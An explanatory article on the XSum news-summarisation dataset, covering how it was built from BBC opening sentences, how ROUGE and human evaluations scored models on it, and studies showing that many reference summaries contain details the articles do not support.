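# XSum: one-sentence news summaries as training targets and their effect on factual faithfulness

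## How news summarisation models were trained and scored before 2018

XSum, short for "extreme summarization", is a dataset of BBC news articles paired with one-sentence summaries. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced it in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* as a task on which a model could not do well by copying sentences from the article. Each summary is the sentence that opened the article on the BBC's website, which the researchers separated from the rest of the text. Journalists write opening sentences for people who are about to read on, and these sentences often contain a name or date that the rest of the article never repeats. A model trained to produce them from the rest of the article therefore learns to supply details missing from the text it is given. For that reason, XSum became a much-studied case of hallucination, in which a language model states things that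 its input does not support.

The design was a reaction to the way researchers trained and scored summarisation models at the time.

### Learning from reference summaries

A neural summarisation model learns from pairs of texts. One is the source article, which the model reads. The other is the reference summary, which comes with the dataset and which papers also call the gold summary. In training, the reference summary is the training target, the output that the model should produce. The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Likelihood training adjusts the model so that the tokens of the target get as much probability as possible. For a source article D and a target with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training maximises

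$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},D;\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, the longer version of their XSum paper, give this formula with some extra terms for the article's topic. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, reverse the sign and take the average over the tokens, which makes it a loss to minimise. During training the model gets the true earlier tokens of the target at every step, whatever it would have written itself. At test time it has no target and continues from its own output.

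Suppose that a target summary contains the year 2016 but the source article mentions no year. A model that gives "2016" a probability of 0.01 at that point incurs a loss of 4.6 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.01). At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.7. Training raises the probability of "2016" just as it would for a word that appears in the article, because the loss does not depend on whether the article supports the token. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that maximising the likelihood of the reference summary does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to its source.

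Summaries come in two broad kinds. An extractive summary consists of passages from the source article, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summary has wording of its own, as most summaries by people do. To measure how abstractive a summary is, researchers count its novel n-grams, the runs of n words that do not occur in the source article. Take an invented article:

> The blaze began in the kitchen of Hartley Primary before dawn on Monday, and the building burned to the ground. Two firefighters went to hospital. None of the 200 pupils had arrived. Head teacher Anna Reed said lessons would resume in a church hall.

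Suppose an article's reference summary is "A fire has destroyed a school in Leeds." Five of the eight words are novel (fire, has, destroyed, school, Leeds), and so are all seven of the two-word sequences, or bigrams. "Destroyed" rewords the article's "burned to the ground", while "Leeds" is new information. Both count as novel, so a high share of novel n-grams can reflect good paraphrase, added facts or both. See and colleagues found the same problem with model output. Their weakest model produced more novel n-grams than their best one, but many of these were mistakes.

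### Scoring with ROUGE

To score a model, researchers have it summarise articles it was not trained on and compare the results with the reference summaries. The usual measure is ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Say that a model summarises the invented article as "Fire destroyed a Leeds school on Monday." Apart from capitals, this sentence and the reference share five words: fire, destroyed, a, Leeds and school. (The reference has "a" twice and the model's sentence has it once, so it counts once.) Five of the model's seven words match, a precision of 0.71, and they cover five of the reference's eight, a recall of 0.63. Papers generally report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

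$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{2\times 5}{7+8}=0.67$$

or 66.7 on the scale of 0 to 100 that most tables use. The only common bigram is "destroyed a", so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 1 / (6 + 7), about 0.15. The longest common sequence is "fire destroyed a school", four words, and ROUGE-L comes to 2 × 4 / 15, or 0.53.

ROUGE is calculated without the source article, and one of the five matches is "Leeds", so the score is a doubtful guide to faithfulness. It also penalises different wording. See and colleagues give the example of a news story whose reference summary reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". Their alternative, "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", is a good summary of the story but scores zero. Having several reference summaries per article would reduce the problem, and ROUGE was designed with that in mind, but the large datasets have only one.

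### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if everything in it is stated in the source article or follows from it. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the article says so. "Fire destroyed Hartley Primary on Monday" is faithful, because paraphrase and inference are allowed. Maynez and colleagues call unsupported content "hallucination" and divide it by where the material comes from. In an intrinsic error, the model misuses information that is in the article. "A fire at Hartley Primary put two pupils in hospital" takes the number and the hospital from the text but attaches them to the wrong people. In an extrinsic error, the model adds information that is not in the article. "A fire has destroyed a school in Leeds" is an extrinsic error even if Hartley Primary really is in Leeds, in which case the sentence is factual but unfaithful. If it said "Bradford" instead, it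 would be neither faithful nor factual.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) use "intrinsic" only for output that contradicts the source. This definition is narrower than one that covers any misuse of the article's material, since a summary can misuse material without contradicting it. They also note that some researchers use "factual" to mean true to the source, which makes it a synonym for "faithful".

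Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add a true detail that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they lead to a better summary, arguing that people also draw on background knowledge when they summarise. According to Ji and colleagues, most of the literature is more cautious, because nobody can check the added detail against the source.

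### From hand-written to harvested datasets

The older datasets came from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations for summarisation systems. People wrote several high-quality summaries of each article specially for DUC, which was expensive, so the datasets stayed small. The single-document set from 2002 has 567 documents, enough to compare finished systems but far too few to train a neural network. *SummaRuNNer* (2016), an early neural extractive model, used it as an extra test set.

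Researchers used existing text that resembled summaries as training targets. Some trained models to recreate the headlines of nearly ten million newswire articles in the Gigaword corpus from each article's first sentence. The New York Times corpus contains several hundred thousand articles from 1987 to 2007 with abstracts written by library scientists.

Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues created the most widely used dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, to test reading comprehension, as described in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015). *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) explains that human-annotated data for this task were scarce. Both news sites printed a few bullet points with each story, so Hermann's group blanked out a name in a bullet point and had the model fill it in from the story. In *Abstractive Text Summarization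 Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), Ramesh Nallapati and colleagues put the names back and treated each story's bullet points together as a summary of several sentences, which gave them 286,817 training pairs.

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million article-summary pairs from 38 publishers for *Newsroom*. The summaries are the short descriptions that editors put in a web page's code for search engines and social media.

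### Why copying the opening scored so well

The simplest news summariser returns the first few sentences of the article, a baseline researchers call "lead" or "lead-3". The extractive oracle gives a ceiling for copying whole sentences. It uses the reference summary, which a real system would not have, to pick the set of article sentences with the highest possible ROUGE score. Narayan and colleagues computed both for the large datasets.

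| Dataset | Training articles | Novel bigrams in references | ROUGE-1, opening sentences | ROUGE-1, extractive oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 90,266 | 54% | 29.2 | 50.4 |
| Daily Mail | 196,961 | 54% | 40.7 | 55.1 |
| New York Times | 589,284 | 56% | 31.9 | 52.1 |
| Newsroom | 992,966 | 47% | 33.0 | 57.1 |

Trained models had trouble beating a summary made of the article's opening sentences. On the combined CNN/Daily Mail set, See and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 of 39.53 from their best model and 40.34 from the first three sentences. Grusky and colleagues trained the same kind of model on Newsroom, where it scored 26.0 and the opening sentences scored 30.5. Two more years of work on CNN/Daily Mail changed little. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues collected the output of ten abstractive models and found ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.5, with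 five of the ten below the opening-sentence baseline of 40.2.

This is partly because journalists put the most newsworthy material first and the background after it, a layout known as the inverted pyramid. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, nearly 60% of the choices fell in the first third of the text. See and colleagues found that their model scored better when it read only the first 400 tokens of an article than when it read the first 800.

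The use of a single reference is also part of the reason, because people disagree about what matters in a story. In another experiment by Kryściński and colleagues, five people summarised each article and marked the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged between 16 and 17 sentences, and on average fewer than one sentence per article was marked by three or more people. A model that chooses its own content and wording can therefore differ from the reference in both, while copying the article's opening is likely to score well.

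See and colleagues built a pointer-generator model, which at each step can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. It reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time. Narayan and colleagues argue that systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail or the New York Times inevitably learn to copy. The training data seems to be only part of the cause, because the CNN/Daily Mail references copy whole sentences just 1.3% of the time, and more than half of their bigrams are novel. See and colleagues noticed that their model favoured copying much more at test time than in training, and they suspect this is because it no longer had the reference to guide it word by word.

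Still, models had little to gain from rewording on these datasets, so their copying did not show whether they could reword. Grusky and colleagues had sorted Newsroom into thirds by how much the reference summaries borrow from the articles, and their results suggested that copying would work less well on a more abstractive dataset. In the most extractive third, using an article's opening as the summary beat their best trained model on ROUGE-1 by 53.1 to 39.1. In the most abstractive third, the model scored slightly higher, 14.7 to 13.7. Narayan and colleagues wanted a whole dataset on which copying would fail, with one consistent style of summary.

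Copying did help models keep facts straight. When See and colleagues trained a model without a copying mechanism, it changed a Nigerian president's confidence that he could "thwart criminals" into a plan to "destabilize nigeria's economy", apparently because "thwart" was a rare word. With the mechanism, the model nearly always got such details right. But copying did not prevent every error, even on CNN/Daily Mail. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual inconsistencies in 60.

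When researchers harvest pairs of texts that nobody wrote as source and summary, the second text may contain information that the first does not support. Wiseman and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 for models that turn tables of data into prose, and Maynez and colleagues cite them for it. Ji and colleagues count such divergence as the main way data cause hallucination.

The faults that researchers could count in the news datasets were cruder. Kryściński and colleagues searched the references for links to other stories, placeholder text and stray web code, and found them in about 3% of Newsroom, in 0.5% of the CNN/Daily Mail training pairs and in 4% of its test pairs. Simple pattern-matching can find a leftover link, but a person or model has to read both texts to notice that a well-formed sentence names a city the article never mentions.

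## How XSum was built in 2018 from the first sentences of BBC articles

The journalist who wrote a BBC news story usually also wrote its opening sentence, which the website often showed in bold. Narayan and colleagues, then at the University of Edinburgh, treated this sentence as an answer to the question "What is the article about?" The BBC had published hundreds of thousands of these sentences in a consistent style.

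### From web page to training pair

The researchers followed the method that Hermann's group had used for CNN and the Daily Mail. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The articles date from 2010 to 2017 and cover subjects from politics and sport to weather and family life. Each page's HTML marks the opening sentence with its own class, `story-body_introduction`, so a program can find it without analysing the text. The researchers removed this sentence to serve as the reference summary and used the rest of the body as the source article. Their files also contain the headline, but XSum does not use it, according to the loading script by Hugging Face (2020), a company that hosts datasets. A model's input therefore lacks both the headline and the opening sentence, where a journalist is most likely to say plainly who did what and where.

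The researchers used the identifier in each BBC article's web address to divide the collection at random into 204,045 pairs for training, 11,332 for validation (comparing settings during development) and 11,334 for testing. Because the split was not based on date or subject, reports on the same election or football club can appear in both the training and test sets. A model may therefore have trained on several other stories about the people in a test article.

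Nobody filtered the pairs or checked whether the rest of each article supported the sentence taken from it. GEM, a collection of text-generation tasks that includes XSum, marks the data as "not validated" and "not filtered" and lists no processing beyond extracting the text from the HTML. Some articles therefore still contained the labels of the page's sharing buttons, such as "Share this with" and "WhatsApp", which Hugging Face's script deletes. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers an uncleaned version of XSum and a default version without such web content. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) mentions articles in Welsh. Some references are not summaries, such as "Match reports from Saturday's Scottish Premiership and Championship games."

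The example in Narayan and colleagues' paper is a report of an accident near Lisbon. Without its opening sentence, the article begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", and readers learn only in the next sentence that two people died and that a plane was involved. Here is the removed sentence in five pieces, next to the passages that support them.

| Reference summary | Source article |
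|---|---|
| "A man and a child" | "a middle-aged man and a young girl" |
| "have been killed after" | "died after they were unable to avoid the plane" |
| "a light aircraft" | "a small recreational plane" |
| "made an emergency landing" | "the plane made its emergency landing" |
| "on a beach in Portugal" | "Sao Joao beach in Caparica, south-west of Lisbon" |

The article never mentions Portugal, but anyone who knows where Lisbon is can infer it. To write this summary, a model has to gather facts from several parts of the article, reword them and draw a small inference, which is what the researchers wanted to test. Everything in the summary follows from the article, which is not true of every pair in XSum.

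### The case for the design

Narayan and colleagues supported their design by comparing datasets. The Newsroom figures come from their longer 2019 paper and cover only the most abstractive third of that dataset.

| Dataset | Words per article | Words per summary | Novel words | Novel bigrams | Novel 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 761 | 46 | 17% | 54% | 80% |
| Daily Mail | 653 | 55 | 17% | 54% | 80% |
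| Newsroom, most abstractive third | 774 | 21 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| XSum | 431 | 23 | 36% | 83% | 98% |

An XSum summary has about one word for every nineteen in the article. A CNN summary has about one for every seventeen, so the task is "extreme" more because of the one-sentence limit than because of the compression. The share of summary words that don't appear in the article is about twice as high in XSum as in CNN and the Daily Mail, and hardly any four-word sequence in an XSum summary appears in the article.

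Summaries copied from the article score poorly on XSum, as the researchers had hoped. The first sentence of the remaining article text gets a ROUGE-1 of 16.3, and the extractive oracle, which selects the article text that best matches the reference summary, reaches 29.8. Both scores are far below those on the CNN and Daily Mail datasets.

Part of this drop comes from how XSum was built. The researchers removed the summary sentence that opens each BBC story, so the "first sentence" in XSum is really the story's second. It scored hardly better than a sentence picked at random, which scored 15.2. The CNN and Daily Mail bullet points were separate from the story, so removing them left its opening intact. The oracle also had a harder task on XSum because it could take only one sentence, while on the other datasets it could combine several. The low scores show that a model cannot do well on XSum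 by copying, but they are weaker evidence that BBC journalists summarise more abstractively than others.

By these measures, the most abstractive third of Newsroom would have served as well as XSum, and the oracle's score there is almost the same (29.9). Narayan and colleagues prefer XSum for two reasons. First, it has one publisher and one format, whereas Newsroom mixes the practices of many publishers. Second, XSum's references are for people who are reading the article, so they tend to report the news itself. Newsroom's summaries often just indicate a subject, as in "Things were beginning to get ugly in the Democratic race".

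### A model that beat the extractive ceiling

The 2018 paper also introduced a summarisation model, which the researchers called topic-aware. It relies on a separate topic model, a statistical method that groups words into topics according to the articles they occur in. From the XSum training articles, this method derived 512 topics, one of which has "charge", "court", "murder" and "police" among its leading words. It then estimates how strongly each topic figures in a given article, and how strongly each word belongs to each topic. The summariser represents the i-th word of the article as

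$$e_i=[(x_i+p_i);\,(t'_i\otimes t_D)]$$

where xᵢ stands for the word, pᵢ for its position, t′ᵢ for the word's topics and t_D for the article's topics. The symbol ⊗ multiplies the two sets of topic weights entry by entry, so the result is large where the word and the article share a topic. Layers of convolutions then combine neighbouring words, and each higher layer covers a longer stretch of text. The model receives t_D again at every step of writing, to keep the summary on the article's subject. This could also raise the probability of words that are typical of the subject but absent from the article, though the researchers did not test for that.

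All the neural models in the comparison received only the first 400 tokens of each article. The average article is longer, so some references must contain details that appear only after that point.

The topic-aware model scored 31.9 on ROUGE-1, 11.5 on ROUGE-2 and 25.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 29.8, 8.8 and 22.7 for the oracle. Most of the advantage came from the convolutional design, since the same kind of network without topics reached 31.3 on ROUGE-1. Even the pointer-generator of See and colleagues, which had failed to beat the opening sentences on CNN/Daily Mail, narrowly beat the oracle on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Narayan and colleagues took these results as further evidence that XSum was a good test of abstractive summarisation.

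The pointer-generator also copied much less on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail. It took more than 85% of its four-word sequences from the article on CNN/Daily Mail, but only 4% on XSum. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) retrained the model on XSum and measured how much it relied on copying for each word. It seldom copied except for proper names and quotations, but they found its ability to paraphrase limited on both datasets.

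### Two evaluations by people

ROUGE could not show whether the new summaries were good. One test article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The oracle picked a sentence about the candidates of three other parties, which scored 34.1 on ROUGE-1 without mentioning Goldsmith. The summary from the convolutional model without topics scored 53.3, even though it wrongly stated that Goldsmith had been elected mayor. Narayan and colleagues warned that ROUGE can mislead when used alone, and they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge summaries of 50 test articles.

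In one experiment, participants saw an article with two summaries of it and chose the better one. The summaries were the reference and the outputs of four systems, and three people judged every possible pair. A system's score, from −1 to 1, is the share of times its summary was judged better minus the share of times it was judged worse.

In the other experiment, participants saw only a summary and answered questions about the article. The researchers had written two factual questions for each article, 100 in all. Five people answered the questions for each summary. A correct answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

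| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Better minus worse | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive oracle | 29.8 | −0.12 | 16% |
| Pointer-generator | 29.7 | −0.22 | 21% |
| Convolutional, no topics | 31.3 | −0.13 | 31% |
| Convolutional, topic-aware | 31.9 | 0.04 | 46% |
| Reference summaries | – | 0.43 | 97% |

The topic-aware model did better than the other systems in both experiments, and the reference summaries did better still. The results are useful for comparing how much of the reference's content each system conveyed, but they could not show whether a summary contained things that the article did not support.

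The participants who compared summaries had the article in front of them, but the researchers asked them which summary captured important information and which was in well-formed English. A name or date that is not in the article does not make a sentence less fluent, and it can make the sentence look more informative. If a participant rejected a summary because of an unsupported detail, the researchers recorded only that the summary had lost. The references won about 72% of their comparisons, but this figure does not measure how many references the article supported.

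The question-answering experiment had a more basic limitation. The researchers wrote the questions from the reference summary alone, assuming that it contained the article's most important content. In their conference slides' example, the accident in Portugal, the questions ask who died, where it happened and what caused it. The expected answers are a man and a child, a beach in Portugal, and the landing of a light aircraft. All three come from the reference, and the slide includes the note "Document is not Shown". The references' 97% therefore measures how well people can find answers in the sentence that supplied them. If a reference gives a transfer fee that is not in the article, and a question asks for the fee, a summary that keeps to the article loses the marks that the reference earns.

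A system also lost nothing by adding unsupported material that the questions didn't cover. The topic-aware model described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" who "has been chosen to stand" in the election. Maynez and colleagues list "former" as an example of hallucination, because the article contains no mention of Goldsmith having been a candidate before. The two questions asked who would contest the election for the Conservatives and which election it was, and the sentence answers both.

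In 2019, Narayan and colleagues asked people to judge reference summaries against the articles. Three people rated each of 50 XSum references, and 68% of the ratings were "informative", 26% "partially informative" and 6% "uninformative". For the abstractive part of Newsroom, only 49% were "informative". Raters judged whether a summary relayed relevant content from the article, so a summary could be rated "informative" even if it added a detail that wasn't in the article.

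### Paraphrase, added facts and guesses

The share of novel n-grams also fails to distinguish rewording from unsupported content. In the reference about the accident in Portugal, six of the 21 words ("child", "have", "killed", "light", "aircraft" and "Portugal") and 16 of the 20 bigrams do not occur in the article. These shares, 29% and 80%, are close to the averages for the whole dataset, even though the article supports everything in the reference. King and colleagues give an example of a reference with unsupported content. It reports the footballer Brian Graham's move from Hibernian to Cheltenham Town, calls him a striker and says he came on a free transfer. The article does not mention his first name, his position or the absence of a fee, and the words that add these details also count as novel.

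King and colleagues read twenty XSum reference summaries and judged that 18% of the words lacked direct support in the article. They counted 50% of the words in XSum references as novel, meaning absent from the article, which differs somewhat from the original paper's figure. On CNN/Daily Mail, 17% of the words were novel and fewer than 2% lacked support. Twenty summaries are a small sample, but they suggest that a sizeable part of XSum's novel wording adds information rather than paraphrasing the article.

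As on CNN/Daily Mail, a model that could not copy words from the article produced more novel words than better systems did. In the 2019 comparison, this plain sequence-to-sequence model produced 37% novel words, slightly more than the references contained, but Narayan and colleagues noticed that the model tended to produce rare words at random. For instance, when the manager Dick Advocaat resigned from Sunderland, the model's summary was about an "Andre Mccormack".

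This makes the abstractive model's lead over the extractive oracle harder to interpret. The oracle copies one sentence from the article, so it cannot match the reference words that do not appear there, which are more than a third of the total. An abstractive model can match some of those words by rewording, and it can combine facts from several sentences. The researchers wanted to measure these abilities. But a model can also match a novel word by guessing a fact. The Goldsmith reference dates the election to 2016. Maynez and colleagues point out that the year is missing from the article, yet one of the models they tested produced "2016".

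The Cheltenham story shows what a guess can be worth. Take three possible summaries:

- "League Two side Cheltenham Town have signed Graham from Hibernian" leaves out the three missing details. Its ROUGE-1 is 64.
- "League Two side Cheltenham Town have signed Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer" guesses all three correctly and scores 93. The reference differs from it only in having "club" for "side".
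- BART, a pretrained model that King and colleagues used for their experiments, began its summary in the same way but made the player "midfielder Scott Graham", on loan "until the end of the season". All three guesses are wrong, and the score is 53.

In this case, a summary with a right guess scores 29 points higher than the cautious summary, and one with a wrong guess scores 11 points lower. Guessing therefore raises a model's average score if more than about 28% of its guesses are right.

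It therefore matters a lot how predictable the missing words are, and XSum's seem unusually predictable. The topic-aware model scored only 17.0, far below the oracle, when it was trained and tested on the most abstractive third of Newsroom, which has as many novel words as XSum and the same extractive ceiling. Narayan and colleagues attribute the difference to XSum's uniform style and to reference summaries whose content is in the article. A uniform style helps a model match set phrases such as "it has been announced". It may also help the model guess facts, because a model that has learned what a BBC opening sentence usually includes will tend to fill in a position or a year whether or not the article gives one. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 paper has an experiment that separates the points a model gained by rewording from those it gained by guessing.

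## How much of the reference summaries the articles do not support

In 2020, two years after XSum appeared, Maynez and colleagues had people compare its reference summaries with the articles and mark anything the articles did not support. They found unsupported content in 77% of the references. Models trained on XSum produced unsupported content about as often.

### The 2020 annotation

Maynez and colleagues at Google Research drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, the reference and one from each of four models trained on XSum. Two of the models, the pointer-generator and the topic-aware convolutional model, came from the 2018 comparison. The other two were Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One was trained only on XSum. The other, BERTS2S, started from BERT, a model that Google had already trained on a lot of general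 text. The researchers dropped a fifth model, a version of GPT, because of its poor ROUGE scores.

Three annotators, all fluent in English, judged each of the 2,500 summaries after practising on other articles in two pilot studies. An annotator read an article and one summary of it, marked the spans that the article did not support, and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. Paraphrases and inferences counted as supported. The researchers had asked people to judge the quality of summaries in the earlier experiments on XSum, but they told these annotators to ignore it.

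A summary entered the count only if it had at least one word that all three annotators had marked.

| Summaries | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Either kind | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| Convolutional, topic-aware | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Transformer, XSum only | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| BERTS2S | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
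| Reference summaries | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

With 500 references, the sampling error is up to about four percentage points either way, so the references are hard to tell apart from the models' output by their total unsupported content. But the references had more extrinsic content than any model, and less than half as much intrinsic content.

A reference can contain an intrinsic error even when the journalist made no mistake. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" connects them in a way the article does not justify. Models' intrinsic errors more often misrepresented the article, for example by calling Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London.

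The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.71 for the references and between 0.67 and 0.73 for the models. The count included only what all three agreed on, which seems to have lowered it considerably. For a follow-up study, the researchers selected every model summary with at least one marked span and got 1,869 out of 2,000, or 93%, while the unanimous rule gives an average of 77% for the same models. The paper has no such figure for the references, but 76.9% presumably underestimates how many of them at least one careful reader would object to.

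The number of marked words is less informative. The three annotators together marked 1,807 extrinsic spans in the 500 references, with an average length of 7.1 words. Each annotator therefore marked between eight and nine words per reference on average, more than a third of a 23-word sentence. King and colleagues, who counted individual words in their twenty references, found half that share. The gap is probably because the annotators marked whole spans, which can include words that the article supports. In an example from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, an annotator marked an entire model summary about Rory McIlroy's lead in a golf tournament, including "the" and "of", as one extrinsic span.

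Other researchers often cite the 2020 result as a fact about the whole dataset. For example, *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 70% of XSum's references contain "factual inconsistencies". Maynez and colleagues did not annotate any of the training articles, which are the ones a model learns from. The figure probably holds for those too, because Narayan's group split the articles at random and an automatic count of names, described below, is nearly the same for the training and test sets. The term "factual inconsistencies" is more of a problem, because the annotators judged whether the article supported a reference, not whether the reference was true.

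### Were the additions true?

Maynez and colleagues checked whether the models' summaries were true. Three annotators judged each of the 1,869 summaries that had marked spans, and could use the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary passed if all three judged it true, which required evidence for everything in it.

| Model | Summaries with unsupported content | Of all summaries: unsupported content, but true | Of those with unsupported content: not confirmed as true |
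|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 75.3% | 2.6% | 97% |
| Convolutional, topic-aware | 78.5% | 5.4% | 93% |
| Transformer, XSum only | 79.3% | 4.6% | 94% |
| BERTS2S | 73.1% | 7.8% | 89% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were erroneous, but 73.1% of its summaries contained hallucinations and 7.8% were hallucinated but factual, which makes 89.3% of the hallucinated summaries erroneous. For extrinsic content alone, the result is 89.7%. They may have subtracted the 7.8% from 100%, though it is a share of all summaries, including the faithful ones. For the four models together, the result is 93%, so "over 90%" is correct.

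"Erroneous" is also a stronger word than the test justifies. A summary failed if even one detail was wrong. The GPT model correctly added that the London mayoral election was in 2016, but it also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", so its summary counted as not factual. A summary could also fail because of a true detail about a minor local story if the annotators found no evidence for it online. The annotators did agree closely on these judgements, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.91.

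The researchers left the references out of this study because they were "presumably factual". This is a sensible assumption, since a BBC journalist wrote each one with knowledge of the story, but the study did not test it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) gives it some informal support. Annotators for that project corrected references from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, and its researchers report that the unsupported information was usually true.

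### What the missing opening sentence told readers

In *Summaries contain information not contained in the original doc*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about XSum, one user checked about ten random pairs and found that seven of the reference summaries contained information that was not in the articles. The first example in the thread pairs a summary with a report on an Olympic boxing final.

| Reference summary | Source article | Status |
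|---|---|---|
| "Uzbekistan's" | – | Extrinsic |
| "Hasanboy" | – | Extrinsic |
| "Dusmatov won Olympic gold" | Dusmatov won on points, and his opponent was an "Olympic boxing finalist" | Supported by inference |
| "in the men's light-flyweight" | – | Extrinsic |
| "with victory over Colombian" | "from Colombia" | Supported |
| "Yuberjen Herney" | – | Extrinsic |
| "Martinez" | "Martinez, 24" | Supported |

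The article does not support six of the summary's 17 words: the winner's country and first name, the two words for the event, and the loser's two first names. The user who posted the pair pointed out only "Hasanboy". The other additions are easy to miss because the sentence reads naturally and the article is clearly about the same fight.

In the second pair, the reference cites police as saying that "Ten men were arrested after a teenager was stabbed and gun shots were fired". The article describes a 17-year-old with stab wounds and a shotgun fired twice in a nearby street, and says police linked "the men, who have now been bailed" to both incidents. It never says how many men there were, so "Ten" is extrinsic. The user also listed "arrested" as missing, but police in England normally arrest people before bailing them, so a reader who knows this can infer the arrests. An annotator has to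 decide how much background knowledge to allow in an inference. The same question comes up in another pair in the thread, where the reference places a flood outside a "south-west London station" and the article names New Malden and mentions the London Fire Brigade. The user was willing to accept "London" as an inference but not "south-west".

The third pair leaves a model with very little to go on.

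| Reference summary | Source article | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "A jogger" | "The man", in his 20s | "jogger" is extrinsic |
| "has been hit by" | "The crash" | Partly supported: there was a crash and a man was hurt |
| "an unmarked police car" | – | Extrinsic |
| "responding to an emergency call" | – | Extrinsic |
| "leaving him with 'serious life-changing injuries'" | "a head injury and suspected multiple fractures" | The injuries are supported, "life-changing" is extrinsic |

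The article's only hint of a police car is that the IPCC, which then investigated complaints against the police in England and Wales, had taken over the inquiry. A model given this article could report that a man had been hurt in a crash at Leigh-on-Sea in Essex. To match the reference, it would have to guess that he was jogging, that a police car hit him, that the car was unmarked and that its driver was on the way to an emergency.

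XSum articles use phrases such as "the men", "the man" and "the crash" for things introduced in the opening sentence on the BBC's website, which XSum removes and uses as the summary. News writers usually give a person's full name and role at the first mention and then only the surname, so the body of a story often lacks the first name, the job or the country. Guo and colleagues give the example of an article about the cyclist Katie Archibald, which starts "Archibald, 22, dominated the event" but does not specify that the event was the omnium at the European championships in Paris. A children's news item in the Hugging Face thread begins "It's the highest rating a tropical storm can get", where "it" is Hurricane Patricia's category 5 rating, mentioned only in the removed sentence. One user in the thread remarked that some of the articles don't make sense until one has read the summary.

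*XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of BBC articles and summaries in 44 languages, built in a similar way to XSum. When its summaries contained information that was not in the article, more than 75% of the cases were details such as first names, job titles and the full forms of acronyms. One summary had "President-elect Joe Biden" where the article had no "Joe". The researchers did not publish such a breakdown for XSum. The jogger's story suggests that XSum also has references whose central event is missing from the article.

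Short articles seem to be the worst affected, perhaps because they have less room to repeat what the opening said. A second user in the thread checked five XSum articles of under 120 words and found that four of the reference summaries added information. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, noticed the same pattern in a spot check of XL-Sum. Articles of under 100 words, many of them routine police reports or picture stories, very often had summaries with details missing from the article.

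The articles contain other leftover web-page text besides the sharing-button labels. The boxing report opens with "Media playback is not supported on this device" and ends with an invitation to subscribe to a BBC Sport newsletter. The hurricane item starts with a date and "Last updated at 17:44 BST". This text is mostly a nuisance, since a model has to learn to ignore it, but it is sometimes useful. The hurricane item, for example, gives the year only in its date stamp. Some references have a similar fault. When Hasan and colleagues considered using the first line of each BBC page as the summary, as XSum does, they found that it often contained the author's name or the date of the last update. They used the paragraph in bold type instead.

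### Names and numbers

Reading pairs is slow, so Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, measured one part of the problem automatically. They ran a program that recognises named entities, such as people, places and organisations, on every reference summary and looked for each entity in the article. For a reference t and a source article s, their score is

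$$\text{prec}_s=\frac{N(t\cap s)}{N(t)}$$

where N(t) is the number of entities in the reference and N(t ∩ s) is the number that also occur in the article. These are the results for the training sets:

| Dataset | Entities per reference | Found in the article | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 4.36 | 4.21 | 96.5% |
| Newsroom | 2.08 | 1.88 | 90.6% |
| XSum | 2.08 | 1.64 | 79.0% |

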